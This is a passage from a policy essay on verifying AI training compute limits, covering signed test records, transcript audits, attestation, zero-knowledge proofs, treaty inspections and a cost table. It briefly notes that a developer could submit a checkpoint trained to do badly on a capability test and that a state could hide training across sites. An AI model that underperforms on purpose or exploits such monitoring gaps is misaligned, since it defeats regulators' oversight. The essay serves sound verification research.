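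A signed record is the least demanding level that suffices here, but it must be combined with a compute count to show when each test is due. An outside evaluator hashes the checkpoint, runs the test and signs the hash and score together. If neither side wants to show the other its files, they can run the test in a trusted execution environment.

The signature alone doesn't prove that the checkpoint came from the licensed run. A developer could hand over an older checkpoint, or one it had trained to do badly on the test. An auditor can guard against this by repeating a short stretch of training from the tested checkpoint and confirming that it produces the next one. For the last test, the auditor only needs to compare the checkpoint's hash with the released model's.

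Most of the cost depends on whether training has to stop for each test. If a 90-day run paused for one day at each of the nine intermediate tests, it would take 10% longer. The developer could instead test a copy while training continued, but a bad result would then arrive after another day of training, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This seems acceptable for the early tests, but a regulator might want training to pause once the scores come close to the limit.

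The record would prove that the tests took place on the right model at the right time, but not that the model lacks the abilities in question. The regulator has to trust the evaluator's skill and honesty. If the test runs on protected hardware, the regulator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually reasonable within one country.

### A treaty cap between rivals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while keeping current safe applications available. They treat verification as key to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

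None of the six levels is enough for such a cap. Usage records come from the state under suspicion, and even a perfect proof covers only declared runs. The verifier needs both evidence about declared runs and a way to look for undeclared chips.

The easiest method to set up is to switch the large data centres off. Inspectors can confirm that a building is idle without learning any secrets, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging from a distance can detect the heat of undeclared sites. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a pause agreed today would have to work roughly like this, with shutdowns, inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the evidence on the tools' readiness supports him. Once the tools are ready, the data centres could be switched back on.

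A shutdown needs little inspection, but it is very expensive for everyone else because the same chips serve users. If the data centres stay on, the cheapest credible package is probably a register of chips with regular inspections, power meters and network taps at the large sites, and reruns of a sample of the declared work on a cluster that both sides trust. Each state would also draw on its own intelligence services. Researchers have tested only parts of this package, mostly at a small scale.

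The treaty would also need a generous margin for error. In the earlier example, one site with 100,000 H100s had a 5% gap in its accounts, enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month. Twenty such sites would have a combined gap of about 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to reach a 10^26 FLOP cap in one month. To use that combined gap for one model, the state would have to train it across all twenty sites without the network taps recording the traffic between them. The taps therefore matter more as the number of sites grows, and negotiators have to consider the combined gap across all sites.

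Even the full package would leave small runs and well-hidden stocks of chips unverified. It also wouldn't show what the permitted models can do, which matters because the same amount of compute produces more capable models as methods improve. Each state would have to trust the jointly inspected equipment and its own intelligence service, but not the other side's records.

### The levels compared

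The table separates measured costs from estimates and calculations. A dash means the studies discussed so far contain no measurement. The last column is a judgement based on each method's weaknesses, since nobody has tested any of the methods against a state. The final row covers inspections and chip tracking, which are needed to find undeclared runs but aren't a level of guarantee about a run.

| Level | Readiness | Cost: measured | Cost: estimated or calculated | Secrets disclosed | Resistance to a determined state |
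|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage accounting | Billing records ready; secure chip meters not built | — | Mostly staff time | Few | Low |
| Workload classification | Tests on up to eight chips at once; whole buildings only in simulation | 3.06% of permitted 30-second windows falsely flagged (Rahman and Tajdari) | About 100 inspectors for 5,000 machines, with favourable assumptions | Few, if analysis stays on site | Low with the owner's readings; moderate with an outside meter |
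| Transcript audit | Works on small models | Up to 19% more time per step (Liu and Sharma) | About 1% of training compute to repeat 1% of the steps | Nearly everything, unless an isolated cluster does the repeats | Moderate for declared runs; none for hidden ones |
| Attestation | On sale for single servers; unsolved for large clusters | 11–24% more time per step on eight accelerators (Asad and Grunseid) | $10–100 million to develop a full monitoring device (Petrie and Aarne) | As few as the parties agree | Low with current chips; higher with sealed, jointly inspected devices |
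| Zero-knowledge proof | Small models, fine-tuning steps and test scores | About 1,000 times the running time for a fine-tuning step (Xia and colleagues) | 2–10% of training cost for sampled proofs; about 500,000 times the computation for a full proof | Almost none | High for the proved statement; none for hidden runs |
| Automatic rule check | Research systems for narrow rules | — | $15,000–25,000 to check a compute limit, using a proof system that nobody has built | As little as a yes or no | No better than the evidence it reads |
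| Inspections and chip tracking | Inspections possible now; many chips can't report their location | — | About 2,600 inspections a year in the US to find a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP (Parshall) | Depends on access | Moderate, if inspectors can go where they like |

The measured costs come from small systems, and it isn't clear how they would change on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The estimates are even less reliable, since several are for systems that nobody has built.

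### How much verification is enough?

One side of the main dispute wants to start domestically with simple tools. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence while public bodies check their claims. They argue that acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law produces evidence for better rules later. They call SB 53 a critical first step but say that California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

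Some experience supports this side. Ansari concludes that the 2023 US executive order, before its revocation, showed that compute reporting was workable for the administration and for cloud providers. He adds that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company tried to cheat. SB 53 has the same weakness. It was meant to "trust but verify", but for training runs it relies much more on trust than on verification.

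The other side thinks that reports and fines can't work between rivals, because a state can't fine another state or rely on whistleblowers whom the other government can jail. Shih and colleagues, writing for the Safe AI Forum, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They want both countries to trust the research that produces the verification tools, and they present this work as preparation for more capable systems that may need more ambitious rules. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

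Presidents Trump and Xi created a diplomatic opening at their Beijing summit in May 2026, when they agreed on government talks about AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could undermine the talks. Amodo reports that in July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

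The best argument for preparing early is how long it takes. Ansari cites an estimate that secure controls on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If the work started in December 2026, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Such controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and he thinks that may last only about that long. Governments therefore have to decide whether to pay for the work well before they know whether they will need it.

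A treaty signed in 2028 would gain nothing from a chip that arrives in 2033, and governments might use the missing technology as an excuse to put off an agreement. I think these objections are right about the next few years, and they are a reason to work first on things that could be ready sooner, such as seals, power meters, network taps and a cluster for repeating declared work. The slower research is still worth doing, because Petrie and Aarne's upper estimate for a full monitoring device is $100 million, about the same as the training budget in the examples above.

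The two sides mostly worry about different cheaters. Records and occasional audits can hold a company to a reporting duty if it fears fines, lawsuits and its own employees, but a state needs much closer checking. Neither side's argument is a reason to delay the other's programme, unless the two programmes compete for the same small group of experts, which they may well do.

Legislators could also help with both at little cost by requiring developers to submit hashes of their datasets, code and checkpoints to a regulator during each large run, and to keep a few dozen of the checkpoints. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already contain a similar rule, which requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 50 full checkpoints would take up about 245 terabytes. The regulator would learn almost nothing from the hashes at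 first, but an auditor could use them years later to check a disputed run. Hashes created only after a dispute begins are much less useful, because the developer has already had time to change the files.
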